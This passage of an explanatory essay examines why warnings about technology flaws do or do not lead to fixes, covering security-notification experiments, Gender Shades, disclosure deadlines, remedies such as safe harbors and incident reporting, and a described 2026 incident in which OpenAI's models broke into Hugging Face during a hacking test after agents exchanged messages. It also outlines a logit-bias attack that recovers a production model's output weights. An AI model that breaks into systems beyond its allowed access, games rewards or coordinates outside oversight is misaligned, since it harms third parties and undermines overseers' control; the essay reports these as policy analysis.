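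An earlier randomized experiment, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, found no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered. Reports about infected websites came from an individual, a university and an anti-malware organization, and detailed reports again increased cleanup. The German law group may have done better because a lawyer's letter suggests a lawsuit, rather than because people trust lawyers more. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found that letters about security flaws were more effective than emails.

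Google has an advantage over all these senders because its browser can warn visitors away from a dangerous site. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined 760,935 cases of website hijacking and found that contacting the owner directly raised the likelihood of cleanup by more than 50%. However, the owners Google could contact had signed up for its website tools, so they may have been more careful than the rest.

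A large AI company is much easier to reach than a webmaster. OpenAI confirmed receipt of Preamble's first email in half an hour, so better delivery would have changed little. Delivery matters more for the many companies that build products on someone else's model. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contacts for so many affected parties as a new challenge for security researchers.

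### Naming companies in public

The closest thing to such an experiment on AI companies concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. They chose the photographs to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

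The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 without naming any company, then published them with the names in February 2018. The New York Times ran an article headlined "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy." That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
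|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of the private notice, and error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers had not given anyone the photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained their products to pass the test.

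The results show that the named companies improved, but they don't establish that naming caused it. To estimate the effect, one would calculate

$$\text{effect of naming} = \text{change at named companies} - \text{change at unnamed companies}$$

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so how much they improved after that is unknown. The named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have needed an error rate of 14% to 17% in 2017, and Kairos one of 12% to 15%. Both rates would have been higher than IBM's, which was the highest of the three companies tested that year. General progress across all companies could therefore explain the whole difference, but this explanation is not very convincing.

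Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos knew about the problem and still did worse than the three companies that study had named. For those three, the private notice, the publicity and the competition among them also came too close together for their effects to be separated. IBM had improved results ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February, so it must have started work before the newspaper article. It may have responded to the private warning, or to the knowledge that publication was coming.

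Warnings before *Gender Shades* had accomplished less. A US government test of face recognition in 2002 found that most of the top systems identified women less reliably than men. In 2012, *Face Recognition Performance* reported that commercial systems were less accurate on women, Black people and adults aged 18 to 30. Both concerned matching a face to an identity rather than guessing gender, but they pointed to the same general weakness. *Gender Shades* named products and also looked at sex and skin color together, which revealed error rates above 34% on darker-skinned women for two products whose overall rates were around 10% to 12%.

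Publicity can also make a company defensive. Amazon disputed the 2019 results, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its face recognition software and that guessing gender was not the same as identifying a suspect. The company suspended police use of the software in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

### Deadlines

Security researchers often tell a vendor in advance when they will publish. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut users' average wait from 100 days to 40.

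The study was not a randomized experiment, so people may have been quicker to publish flaws that vendors were about to fix anyway, though the researchers tried to account for differences such as severity. Publishing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, so a faster patch doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

Since it began in 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. If a vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details, sometimes after a short extension. Vendors fixed more than 93% of the 376 flaws reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Without a control group, these figures don't show how much the deadline contributed, and few outsiders have Google's reputation or ability to draw attention to a flaw.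 In 2025 the team also began announcing each report within a week, without details of the flaw, so that companies using the affected software could prepare for a patch.

Deadlines work less well for weaknesses that have no patch. If Preamble had given OpenAI 90 days to fix prompt injection in May 2022, OpenAI could not have met the deadline, but publication at the deadline would still have warned developers building on GPT-3 about a month before Goodside did. A deadline makes more sense for the part of a weakness that a vendor can repair, such as the image leak in NotebookLM. Google fixed that leak in the month Rehberger published it, about four months after he reported it. The timing suggests that publication helped, though Google may already have had the repair ready.

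### A warning that companies heeded

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that vendors dealt with before the public knew of it. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens it knows, by multiplying the list by a table of weights, $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

A model's vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, while $d$ is at most a few thousand in many models. The lists of scores can therefore vary in no more than $d$ independent directions, whatever prompts the attacker uses. By collecting enough lists and counting those directions, the attacker learns $d$, which companies often keep secret. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same data, apart from some ambiguity in how its columns combine.

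OpenAI's service showed customers only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it let them raise the score of any token. An attacker could raise a token's score until it appeared among the most likely ones, then subtract the increase to recover the original score. Carlini and his colleagues recovered the whole table for two of OpenAI's older models for under $20, and OpenAI confirmed that the result was correct. The researchers estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, would cost less than $2,000.

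OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder. Almost every circumstance favored acting on the warning. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on the companies' own products, and the companies could check the results against weights they already had. The attack relied on a combination of features that the companies could restrict without retraining their models. Several of the researchers worked at Google and were unlikely to seem alarmist. The companies also stood to lose their own property.

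One case can't show which of these mattered most. Researchers first published attacks that copied models in 2016, so the general warning had been public for almost eight years when companies acted on this specific one.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in got a political response

By late August 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. Politicians could have read about reward hacking at any time in the previous ten years, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about the message board its staff saw in May.

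Those earlier signs had no obvious victim, whereas the break-in affected Hugging Face, a known company with its own account of what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to the test. It could also have a legal claim, which gives officials something to investigate. Most people understand what it means for a company's software to break into another company's servers, but they need an explanation of rewards to see why a boat going in circles is worrying.

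OpenAI also treated the event as serious, calling it the first known incident of its kind. Tesla had dismissed Tencent's sticker attack as unrealistic, so an official would have needed an engineer to decide who was right. In July 2026, by contrast, the two companies involved largely agreed on what had happened.

This case combined a victim, a simple story and an admission by the company, so we can't tell which of them was necessary. *Gender Shades* suggests that an admission isn't always needed. Its result was easy to understand and there were people affected, and companies responded even though the work came from outsiders. Politicians, however, may respond mainly to harm, no matter how well researchers present a warning. If so, a demonstration that causes no damage will rarely get the same attention.

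### Which remedies would help?

Each proposed remedy addresses a different point at which a warning can fail. Most have only indirect evidence from other fields.

| Remedy | Step it repairs | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for researchers | Reporting the flaw | Voluntary promises by some companies | No direct test |
| Shared system for AI flaw reports | Reaching everyone who can act | Proposal | Mixed results from website experiments |
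| Whistleblower protection | Getting past managers who won't act | Law in California since January 2026 | Studies of corporate fraud |
| Duty to report incidents | Informing regulators | Law in California and the EU | Too new to judge |
| Conditions for halting a test | Acting in time | OpenAI is adopting some | Practice in medical trials |
| Independent investigation | Checking the result | Case by case | Individual cases |

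In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing a system in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing or banning them, and it is less clear how it applies to tests for bias or harmful answers. A safe harbor would help researchers who stay silent out of fear. It would do less for the researchers Lent and colleagues described, who don't report flaws because their field doesn't expect it and writing to every vendor takes too long.

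A shared reporting system would address that second problem. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form and a central body to send each report to every affected developer. Intermediaries had mixed results in the website experiments. When Li, Durumeric and colleagues gave their findings to the US government's emergency team to pass on, the affected networks fixed no more flaws than the control group, and the researchers suspected that the team had forwarded nothing. But in the experiment by Stock and colleagues, intermediaries achieved the highest repair rate for newly discovered flaws. One closed community of security professionals accounted for about half of the reports opened in the intermediary group. A central body for AI flaws would therefore need people whom vendors trust, and a record of whether it had passed on each report.

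California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developers from punishing employees who work on serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring had already reached top executives, so a channel alone would not have helped them. Protection from punishment might have let them take the complaint to the state, if they could show that the danger was serious enough.

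Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, may matter as well as protection. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of what the government recovers, they brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Other differences between healthcare and those industries may also explain some of the gap.

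The same law gives developers 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine them for violations a year later.

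These duties mostly begin after harm, so they do little for early warnings. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might still qualify as deception because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, though a lawyer could argue either side. The message board in May would have been even less likely to qualify. Requiring companies to report near misses would capture more such signs, but it would also give regulators a triage problem like curl's.

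A company could also decide before a test begins what would require staff to stop it. Medical researchers do this because people who have spent years on a drug may be slow to see that it is harming patients. In 1989, the monitors of an American trial of heart-rhythm drugs halted treatment with two of the drugs after finding more deaths among patients taking them than among those taking a placebo. An AI company could require staff to stop a test whenever agents that should work separately start exchanging messages. That rule would have required OpenAI's on-call staff to stop ExploitGym on June 27, 2026, even if they thought the messages were harmless. Such a rule would sometimes stop a safe test, and it covers only dangers that someone thought of beforehand, but it is still a sensible precaution when a pause means losing a few days of computing.

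An outside investigation can check whether a company has fixed the underlying cause of an incident as well as the part that failed. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In 2024 it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticized the company's security culture. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. METR's investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and their agreement with the company excluded how its staff had handled the incident. An investigator with the power to demand records could have investigated who decided on June 27 that the test didn't need to stop, and why.
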